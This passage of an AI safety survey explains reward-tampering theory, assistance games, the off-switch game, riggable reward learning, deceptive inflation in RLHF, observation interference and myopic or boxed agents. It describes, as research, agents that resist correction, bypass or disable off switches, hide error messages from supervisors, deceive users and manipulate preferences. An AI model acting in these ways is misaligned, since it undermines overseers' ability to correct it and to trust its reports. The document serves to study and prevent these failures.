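The agent's best policy is to set both parameters to +1 and collect everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it then receives a reward of 2 at each step, although the intended reward is 0. The diagram contains both the path the designers want, action → S_t → reward, and a
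second path, action → Θ_t → reward. Nothing in the mathematics of an ordinary decision process distinguishes the two, so the second path counts as tampering only because of what the designers expect.

### Scoring the future with the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with what may be the first solution, published in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The agent imagines the future states that a plan would produce and scores them all with the reward function it has now. At step k, it maximises

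Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), over all later steps t

This objective differs from the standard one only in replacing Θ_t with Θ_k. This removes the arrows from later reward functions to the rewards in the agent's plan, so the agent gains nothing by setting both parameters to +1. The agent also cannot change Θ_k, because Θ_k was already in place when it chose its action.

Under this design, called current-reward-function optimisation, the agent's plans change if the reward function changes. For example, an agent that has spent ten steps pushing rocks into the goal area may spend the next ten pushing them out. Its behaviour depends on whether it takes such changes into account.

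An agent with foresight predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function it has by then. One path through the reward function therefore remains: action → Θ₂ → next action → S₃ → reward. The agent can benefit from keeping its current reward function, so that its later actions serve its present goal. In the grid, it stays off the parameter tiles, but it also avoids the user and collects rocks for the rest of the game. An agent without foresight plans as if today's reward function will guide all its later actions. Its diagram has no path through later reward functions, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a correction.

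Suppose, for example, that the agent's current reward function gives +1 for each step with a rock in the goal area and −1 for each step with a diamond there. Walking straight through the user's tile leaves the agent 50 steps with an object in the goal area, while a detour around the user leaves it 48. The agent with foresight predicts that if it walks straight through, the user will correct its reward function and it will then deliver a diamond, which its current function scores at −50. It takes the detour because delivering a rock that way scores 48. The agent without foresight ignores the possible correction, compares 50 steps of rock with 48, and walks straight through. The user corrects its reward function, and from then on it collects diamonds.

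The second agent does what the designers intended because the direct route happens to cross the user's tile. If the user stood in a far corner, it would keep collecting rocks, since it gains nothing by being corrected. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Designers may also make this choice unintentionally when they pick a learning algorithm. Some versions of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent actually does next, may have foresight, while Q-learning, which assumes that the best action will come next, may lack it.

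Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that it scores states of the world rather than future reward functions. Letting other agents read the reward function violates the first assumption, and an agent may then rewrite the function to convince them that it will cooperate. The agent with foresight also requires that the reward function carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function to see how the user reacts.

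*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, an August 2019 blog post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, presented the idea. Commenters on the Alignment Forum replied that it had been around for years and solved only the easy half of the problem, citing a distinction made by the alignment researcher Abram Demski. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes agents that judge plans with their current utility function instead of predicting what that function will output later. This solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem is to define how much a human likes a plan in a way that the agent cannot manipulate.

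The authors agreed that their design matched Demski's. They equated the easy problem with tampering with the reward function and the hard problem with feedback tampering. (The 2021 version of their paper treats feedback tampering as one kind of reward function tampering.) They also said the solution surprised many reinforcement learning researchers, unlike the forum's readers.

Another commenter objected to how neatly the grid separates actions that change the agent's goal from actions that change the world. The reply was that the labels only help people analyse the design, and that the agent only needs to be able to evaluate imagined futures with its current reward function. This is convincing if the reward function is a program, such as a reward model, but less so if the reward comes directly from a person, because the designers would first have to train a reward model, and the agent would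 then optimise for any errors in it.

### Learning the intended reward

An agent that optimises its current reward function has no reason to seek better information about what people want. Everitt and colleagues analyse two designs that give it one. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function Θ* as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. It maximises

Σ E[R(S_t; Θ*) | all the data it will have collected], over all later steps t

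The agent cannot influence Θ*, because no arrow leads to it from any action. Every path from the user's data to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, so by the second rule the agent can benefit only from making the data more informative. In the grid, the agent visits the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is reliable, and would disregard a source it knew to be unreliable.

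The phrase "will have collected" is essential because the agent can value a visit to the user only if it accounts for what it would learn during each plan. If it instead scored every plan with its best guess of Θ* from past data, it would be the same as the agent without foresight, which assigns no value to visiting the user.

The guarantee depends on assumptions similar to those for the previous design. The user's data must affect the world only through the agent's actions, must carry no information about how the world works, and must not enter the reward directly. The main drawback is that the designers have to specify how the data relate to Θ*, because the agent cannot learn this relationship from experience. Designers often assume that the user pursues the intended task more or less rationally, but this does not describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. If the specification is wrong,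 the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. An agent that values information may also go too far to get it, for example by forcibly interrogating the user.

The counterfactual design avoids having to specify this relation. The agent asks what the reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy from the beginning, and it maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ̃_t), over all later steps t

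where Θ̃_t is that hypothetical reward function. The agent's real actions affect the states but not Θ̃_t. In the grid, the harmless policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can work out that this would have produced a reward for diamonds, and it collects diamonds.

The design assumes that the user's way of updating the reward function can be learned and is the same in the real and hypothetical worlds. Its drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the hypothetical world. For example, if the agent breaks something and the user adds a penalty for breakages, the agent may ignore the penalty because nothing would have broken under the harmless policy.

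Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent learns what the user wants but does not anticipate changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no incentive to resist.

### Rewards based on beliefs

A sound reward function can still receive false information. In a second version of the grid, the agent observes only four tiles near it, and its reward function takes only that observation as input. Visiting one special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. A standard learner fills its whole view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. The path is action → camera → observation → reward. None of the previous designs removes this path, because they change which reward function scores the future, not that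 function's input.

If the agent also uses the camera to find its way, it has some reason to keep the view clear. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent no longer has this reason to keep that camera's view clear.

One solution is to let the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. In the grid, the agent could receive reward only if it steps up, steps right and stops. Such a reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but anyone who could write it could usually program the policy directly.

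Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical solution in 2012, which is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs. The agent maximises

Σ R(B_t; Θ), over all later steps t

where B_t is its belief about the state of the world at step t, for example a list of probabilities. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens knows where the picture came from, so its belief about the real diamonds does not change and it earns nothing. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares this with a person's reasons for avoiding methamphetamine. Someone whose goals concern the world can foresee that addiction would replace those goals, and counts this as a bad outcome.

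Observations still affect the agent's beliefs, so basing reward on those beliefs works only if the agent's world model recognises doctored observations. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly. Suppose one model represents 90 per cent confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1) and a retrained model represents it as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent with foresight may therefore resist retraining of its world model. An agent without foresight is indifferent to retraining, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the world model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

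Demski raises a deeper problem with teaching the agent what counts as building a bridge by having people label situations in its world model. The concept "building a bridge" fits the labels, but "a situation that people labelled as bridge-building when training this system" fits them at least as well. More negative examples can't rule out the second concept, because people would have to label an example that did so both positive and negative. This is the problem of the box and the camera again, inside the agent's world model. Demski suggests asking people to judge imaginary worlds that contain no human evaluators, but the agent would then have to explain its beliefs in terms people could understand.

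### Leaving out a chosen path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise several of these designs. They divide the world into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part, for which a good reward is hard to specify and which deliberate action can easily harm. A user's political beliefs are one example, and the agent's own reward function is another. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

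E[U(a, Z_ā)]

Here Z_ā is the course the delicate part would have taken under a default action ā. The agent gets credit for what its action achieves through the rest of the world, but not for what it achieves by changing Z. Current-reward-function optimisation is the special case in which Z is the reward function and the default leaves it unchanged. The counterfactual design takes its default from the harmless policy. Decoupled approval, in which the supervisor judges a different action from the one the agent takes, also fits this scheme.

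In their first example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path beside a river:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, game ends | Reward 1, game ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, game ends |
| Push the person | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

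An ordinary learner pushes the person in and collects a reward of 10. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person will stay on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path for a reward of 1. If it makes a random move 10 per cent of the time, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then uses the short path, which raises its average reward to 1.43. The agent adapts to a change in the delicate state even though it had no reason to cause that change. By the same logic, it would have no reason to help the person out.

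The second experiment simulated recommendation systems that received a reward of 1 for each click. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, so a system could get more clicks by making their tastes predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the platform. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Preferences still drifted, though they did so to some extent even when the recommendations were random.

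An agent with no incentive to cause harm may therefore still cause it as a side effect. For example, a system that only tries to interest a user will radicalise them if the articles they find most interesting are also radicalising. Farquhar and colleagues regard the approach as safe only when the delicate part is stable, meaning that undirected behaviour is unlikely to damage it. They suggest that the code of a reward function may be stable in this sense, since random actions rarely rewrite a program in a useful way. Designers also need a causal model of how the delicate part would have developed. Beyond a single step, they cannot learn this from experiments without further assumptions, but they can compute it with a simulator.

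### Checking the diagram against the system

The path rule is only as reliable as the diagram. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding a recommendation system for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. The diagram then has no path from the recommendations through the user's changed opinions to the reward. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out that if the designers trained the model on the clicks of users whose opinions earlier recommendations had already changed, its predictions include the effect of those changes. The system can then still earn reward by changing people's opinions.

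Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must predict what the original user would click. But the diagram is the same whether or not the model meets this condition. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the analysis can be trusted only if the rules governing the chance and utility nodes do not depend on one another. A reward model could break this independence in the same way if it is trained on ratings from people the system has already influenced.

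Kenton and colleagues also discuss an objection from Paul Christiano about actor-critic learning, in which a critic predicts rewards and an actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. An analyst might draw only the critic as a decision-maker, with accurate prediction as its objective. The path rule would then show no incentive to influence the reward, although the system as a whole clearly acts to increase it. They propose finding the decision-makers by changing how actions affect the world, letting the system adapt, and seeing which parts behave differently. For example, a mouse that usually finds cheese on the right will learn to go left if the experimenter moves the cheese.

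By this test, a policy that has stopped learning is generally not an agent, because it will not adapt to such a change. The agent is the training process that produced it. A diagram of the training objective therefore shows which behaviour training can favour, but the finished policy may not have acquired that behaviour.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, adapt the idea to trained systems. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer its chosen action once another action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. An experimenter can test this by guaranteeing the outcome and checking whether the behaviour changes. The video-game agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for this behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many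 places went for the coin instead of the end of the level.

They also told the language model GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and added that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hinted at monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey". By the test, getting the user to say "monkey" was an instrumental goal. But the test can mislead, because changing a prompt to guarantee an outcome can change other things as well. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm.

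Later work tries to isolate the effect of the incentive. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a benchmark for language-model agents in which one comparison varies only whether a permitted action would help with the task. This shortcut appears in logs, notes and schedules, so the prompt does not suggest it. If the agent takes the action more often when it helps, it is probably responding to the action's usefulness. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) likewise separates describing an incentive from measuring its effect, and notes that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem.

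A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt bears on which agents are likely to find a path to their reward. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the theorem concerns an agent that adapts to every local change in its environment and always does almost as well as the best possible policy. For almost all diagrams that meet certain conditions, the agent's behaviour is enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The approximation becomes exact as the agent's performance becomes perfect. An agent this adaptable must therefore represent how its actions affect its reward, including any route through the supervisor or the score file.

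## Theory of agents that are unsure what the human wants

In direct learning, the agent treats the human's feedback as evidence about an unknown reward. Assistance games extend this to everything the human does. If the human's behaviour is only evidence about the reward, an agent that corrupts that behaviour loses information about the reward and gains nothing. This argument holds in the simplest models, but it is weaker when the human makes mistakes, sees only part of what happens, or comes to want different things because of the agent.

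### A shared objective that only the human knows

In an assistance game, a human and a machine assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) writes the reward as R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_A are the two players' actions, and θ is a set of parameters describing what the human values. θ is fixed before the first move. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human. Because its aim is always the human's reward, an assistant that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself.

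Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as if the machine were not there. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows the drawback with a game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the assistant makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. The true value of θ is 0.52, but the assistant initially considers all values equally likely. A human who ignores the assistant makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The assistant infers that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one item of each kind, worth 1, an assistant that interprets this as a sign that θ is near 0.5 makes 50 of each, worth 50. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach the assistant, giving up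 0.04 on the first two items to gain 3.2 on the rest.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit on learning from a human who acts as if alone. Suppose goal A has one best action, while goal B has two equally good ones, including the best action for A. An assistant that starts out considering the two goals equally likely and sees the human take the shared action can become only two-thirds confident in A, even if the human never makes a mistake.

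*AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that assistance games remove the incentives to deceive that exist in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant's payoff is the human's actual reward, so tricking the human into giving a good rating does not increase it.

### Why an uncertain assistant keeps its off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) applies the model to shutdown. An assistant with a plan can carry it out immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or defer. If it defers, it proposes the plan and waits for the human to either allow it or switch the assistant off. Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

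Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth 4 more because the human stops the plan exactly when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistant strictly prefers to defer to a rational human whenever it thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The result depends on the link between the human's decision and the plan's value. If the plan were stopped at random, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options.

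A human who makes the wrong decision with probability e weakens that link:

Deferring: 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

At e = 0.4 this equals 2, and the assistant no longer gains by deferring. An assistant that is more confident in its plan stops deferring at a lower error rate.

| Probability that the plan is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a faultless human | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
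|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With these payoffs, deferring benefits the assistant only while the human is less likely than the assistant to be wrong. An assistant that learns well will therefore have less and less reason to defer. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch.

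People tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a human who allows a plan of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means a less reliable human. At β = 5, this person decides wrongly about 12 per cent of the time when 10 points are at stake and 45 per cent of the time when 1 point is. If the assistant's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring is

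σ² × (average sensitivity of the human's decision to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the assistant's best guess)

The first term grows with the assistant's uncertainty and the second with the strength of its expectations. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) also analyse a human who may not always be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human first send a signal about their preferences. It proves that the assistant never bypasses a fully rational human, but that when the human is less rational, the assistant leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

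Designers cannot solve the problem by making the assistant as uncertain as possible, because it could not then identify useful plans. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Adding more uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

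### Errors in the prior and other sources of information

The assistant must also start with the right set of possible objectives. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programming errors in the reward function can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the true value of the plan is −10 but the programmers allowed only for +10 and +1. The assistant can then explain a press of the switch only as a mistake, so it expects to gain by preventing the press. Carey argues for systems whose obedience depends on less than an entire prior, such as on one small module that engineers have verified.

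The off-switch game also assumes that the human's decision is the assistant's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In the example with a 0.6 chance of a good plan, deferring to a human who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 5. If the assistant could study the human's past behaviour until it had a 5 per cent chance of misjudging the plan, deciding alone would be worth 5.5. It would then prefer to disable the switch unless the delay reduced that value by more than half a point.

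The penalty for asking must also be close to zero. If the assistant is 99 per cent sure about a plan, asking a human who never makes mistakes adds only 0.1 to the plan's expected value, so even a small penalty for taking up the human's time would make the assistant act without asking.

### Choosing whom to ask

An assistance game fixes θ in advance, but many practical systems learn a reward function from feedback they receive while they work. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask when such an agent can steer what it learns. They describe a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given the agent's complete history of actions and observations.

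A process is uninfluenceable if it amounts to learning a fact about the environment that the agent cannot change. It is unriggable if no policy can change the average reward function the agent expects to end up with. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may still be influenced.

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

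| How the parents would answer | Type of process | Effect of the child's choice |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree | Uninfluenceable | None, because either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to say banker or doctor, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds stay even, but when the parents disagree the choice decides the career |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Riggable | The child earns 10 by asking the mother and 1 by asking the father |

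In the riggable case, the child asks the mother because her answer is easier to satisfy. It asks her even if doing so costs 1 point under either reward function, since 9 is more than 1. Asking the father would have been better under either reward function alone. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, while any riggable process can lead to one if its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

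An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

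An agent may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues placed the child in a small grid where each move reduces the reward by 0.1, and where both parents would say "doctor". Until the agent asks, its reward is the average of the two reward functions, so reaching the banker's money counts as 5. The trained agent goes straight to the money without asking, which scores 4.9 under this average and −0.1 under the doctor's reward function. Its experience already implies what the answer would be, but the learning process changes its reward only if it asks.

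Armstrong and colleagues propose the counterfactual approach of the previous section as a remedy, but they warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an unriggable process must therefore settle much of it in advance, which limits how far they can correct it later.

### What behaviour can reveal

An ideal assistance game avoids rigging because the assistant cannot change θ. The assistant still needs a model of how the human's behaviour depends on θ, and in practice that model will be only approximate. Cohen and colleagues claim that such an assistant faces an ambiguity like the one between the distal and proximal hypotheses. In the software-repair example, it might suppose that the supervisor wants either working software or high scores in the file. Both explanations fit the record if the assistant simply treats a high score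 as a sign that the supervisor has got what they want.

A defender of assistance games can reply that a correct model of the human would rule this out. A supervisor who wanted only high scores could have typed 1 every time, so each honest 0.4 is strong evidence against the second explanation. The assistant can draw this conclusion if it models the supervisor as choosing what to type. The reply is convincing for this pair of explanations, and it shows that an approximate model must still treat the supervisor's scores as choices.

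The designers have to supply the model of how the supervisor chooses scores. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier result that a learner cannot infer both a person's values and their way of choosing actions without further assumptions. Even with a correct model, more than one account of what the supervisor wants may fit the scores. For example, a supervisor who sees only the screen would type the same scores whether they wanted working software or a screen full of passing tests.

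### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

Lang and colleagues study RLHF when the learner sees everything but the human sees only part of it. The human forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever attempt seems better under that belief. Standard RLHF does not account for this gap in what they observe, so it trains the learner to make its work look as good as possible to the human.

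In the paper's main example, an agent installs the software CUDA and can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose that an installation succeeds half the time, that success is worth 6 and failure −5, and that hiding errors lowers either value by 1 because faults become harder to trace. An open attempt is then worth 0.5 on average and a concealed one −0.5. When the log is empty, the human thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure, worth −6, and an 80 per cent chance that it never tried, worth 0. The human therefore values an empty log at −1.2. If a success looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors, concealed attempts appear to be worth 2.4 on average, and training favours them. Open attempts would look better only if the human put the chance of a hidden failure above about 83 per cent.

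Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the policy raises its apparent reward while making the human overestimate its work by more. They also define overjustification, in which a policy gives up real reward to stop the human from underestimating it. For example, a doctoral student might spend a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step. Lang and colleagues prove that when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that maximizes apparent reward but not real reward must show at least one of these faults, compared with a policy that maximizes real reward but not apparent reward.

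The proof assumes that the human doesn't know which policy produced the work. An ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy could judge it correctly even without watching. Lang and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic, so they test a remedy that builds the human's limited view into the learning algorithm. Standard RLHF failed in all four simulated cases, while the adjusted version found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback in that case would leave the reward ambiguous.

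This ambiguity limits the reply to Cohen. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same to the human with or without the command that hides errors, so the human's choices reveal only the average value of the two outcomes. Even with a perfect model of the human and unlimited feedback, a learner could conclude that a successful installation with errors hidden is extremely valuable. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the feedback does determine the reward. They prove that in such cases, small errors in the model of the human's beliefs cause only small errors in what the learner infers.

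### When an aligned assistant hides information

In an assistance game, the same kind of task can give the assistant a reason to reveal errors. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs CUDA, with a 50 per cent chance of success, on a machine that keeps no log. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, the human should not run the experiment and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant shares this payoff, so it turns logging on.

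The same theory shows that even an assistant with exactly the human's goals may interfere with what the human sees. Emmons and colleagues count an action as interference if it gives the human less information than another action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. They find three reasons for such an assistant to interfere.

An assistant may interfere because it knows something that it cannot say. Suppose a human is choosing from a list of CUDA versions and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software. The assistant's best policy is to remove the incompatible versions. A human who knows this policy learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies for the human and the assistant that avoids interference, if interference is judged by the assistant's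 whole policy rather than its separate actions. The assistant also doesn't need to remove anything if it can tell the human everything it knows, without penalty and in terms the human understands.

The assistant may also have a reason to deceive the person in order to learn their preferences. Suppose it needs to know whether someone prefers computers with powerful graphics processors, but neither available machine has one. It can falsely describe one machine as having a powerful graphics processor, see which the person picks and use the answer in later decisions. The person could avoid the deception by agreeing with the assistant on a code in which each choice between the real machines also expresses a preference about graphics, but few people would do this. The problem disappears if the person and the assistant can communicate in both directions.

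Finally, withholding detail may help an error-prone human. In one example, a person must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, so a person who reads the summary expects that setting to be worth 4 on average. If the person follows the same error formula as before with β = 1, they earn about 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. With the manual, they make more mistakes when only 1 point is at stake, and this loss outweighs what they gain from being more careful when 7 points are at stake.

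Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, each with one quality that only the person could see and another that only the assistant might see. Hiding products helped more when the assistant had more private information, and when it had none, hiding them only did harm. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant's best policy was to hide four of the five, which in effect made the choice for the person.

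All this interference benefits the human by construction. But someone who sees a shortened list cannot tell whether the assistant shortened it to help them or to manipulate them. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it.

### Private knowledge and the off switch

The theorem about deferring to a rational human also depends on what each side knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely.

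| Human's system | Run older code | Run newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore gains by bypassing a perfectly rational human who has the same goal.

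Always deferring is among the best policies if the human knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. But giving the human only some of the missing information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, giving the human the full version number instead of just its first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but makes the assistant ask less often. The new information allows a better division of decisions between them, which in this case involves less asking. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the assistant more ways to send messages can have the same effect if it still can't share everything.

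Although these policies maximise the shared payoff, a failure to defer can still matter, because a payoff function may not capture everything people want. An assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise that function may therefore act against people's wider preferences, as Garber and colleagues argue. They leave open how often real situations resemble their examples.

### Preferences that the assistant can change

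All these models assume that the human's preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, θ describes the human's current state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 the first time, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later time at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so its best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on long-term engagement come closest to maximizing this kind of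 total. More careful inference would not help the system, because Bob has no single θ for it to discover.

Judging everything by the person's initial preferences creates other problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will try to keep him one, and will draw him back if he later changes his mind. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. The system encourages him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though his new preferences give that life a reward of −10 per step. Carroll and colleagues place current-reward-function optimisation close to this objective. It gives the system no direct reason to change someone's preferences, but the system may still change them as a means to what the person first wanted.

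They compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

| How the objective judges outcomes | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| By the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| By the person's preferences at the end | Can make manipulation pay even within a single step |
| By the person's preferences at the start | Locks in early preferences, even if the person later regrets them |
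| By the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward harmful influence |
| By preferences at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
| By preferences at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Can still reward influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
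| By one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Requires a value judgement, and can still move the person away from those preferences |
| By every set of preferences the person could have, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | May permit only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues proposed the last objective because people often want to be influenced, for instance by a tutor or a therapist. It allows influence that every possible version of the person would accept. It allows none in Bob's case, because his original self rejects the conspiracy theories.

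Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. Bob might, for instance, be a pupil who hates his first music lesson and loves all the later ones. Because the reward functions and probabilities are identical in the two stories, a system cannot work out from them alone which influence is legitimate, so someone has to make that judgement when choosing the objective.

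## Theory of learners that stay close to the teacher or plan only briefly

Designers can limit the learner instead of perfecting its objective. They can make it plan over a short period, avoid unfamiliar actions or copy what a trusted person would do. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to keep an agent from taking over its reward: myopia, imitation, quantilization, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning. They raise concerns about all five. Several of these designs have safety proofs, but the proofs rest on strong assumptions.

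### A short horizon

Intervening in the reward usually takes preparation that brings a benefit only later. In the software-repair example, tampering increased the agent's total reward only over 34 or more repairs, so an agent with a discount factor of 0 would never attempt it. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls such an agent "time-limited myopic" and gives the example of an agent whose only aim is to imitate a person. That agent would never give the person a simple plan now to make them easier to imitate later.

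A myopic agent will still intervene in its reward if it knows a way that works immediately, such as a single command that overwrites the score before the learning algorithm reads it. A short horizon also makes the agent less useful, because it will not investigate a fault today in order to repair it tomorrow. MONA, the myopic training method from 2025, makes up for this by having a supervisor reward actions that look useful in the long term.

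### The sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Cohen and colleagues, describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that plans over a whole episode while the outside world is kept from affecting its reward. The computer is in a sealed room with the operator, who reads its text and types its rewards. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the agent receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step of the episode before the door opens. The agent could persuade the operator to do something outside, but too late to change any of the episode's rewards. BoMAI chooses its actions only for the current episode, so it has nothing to gain from power in the outside world.

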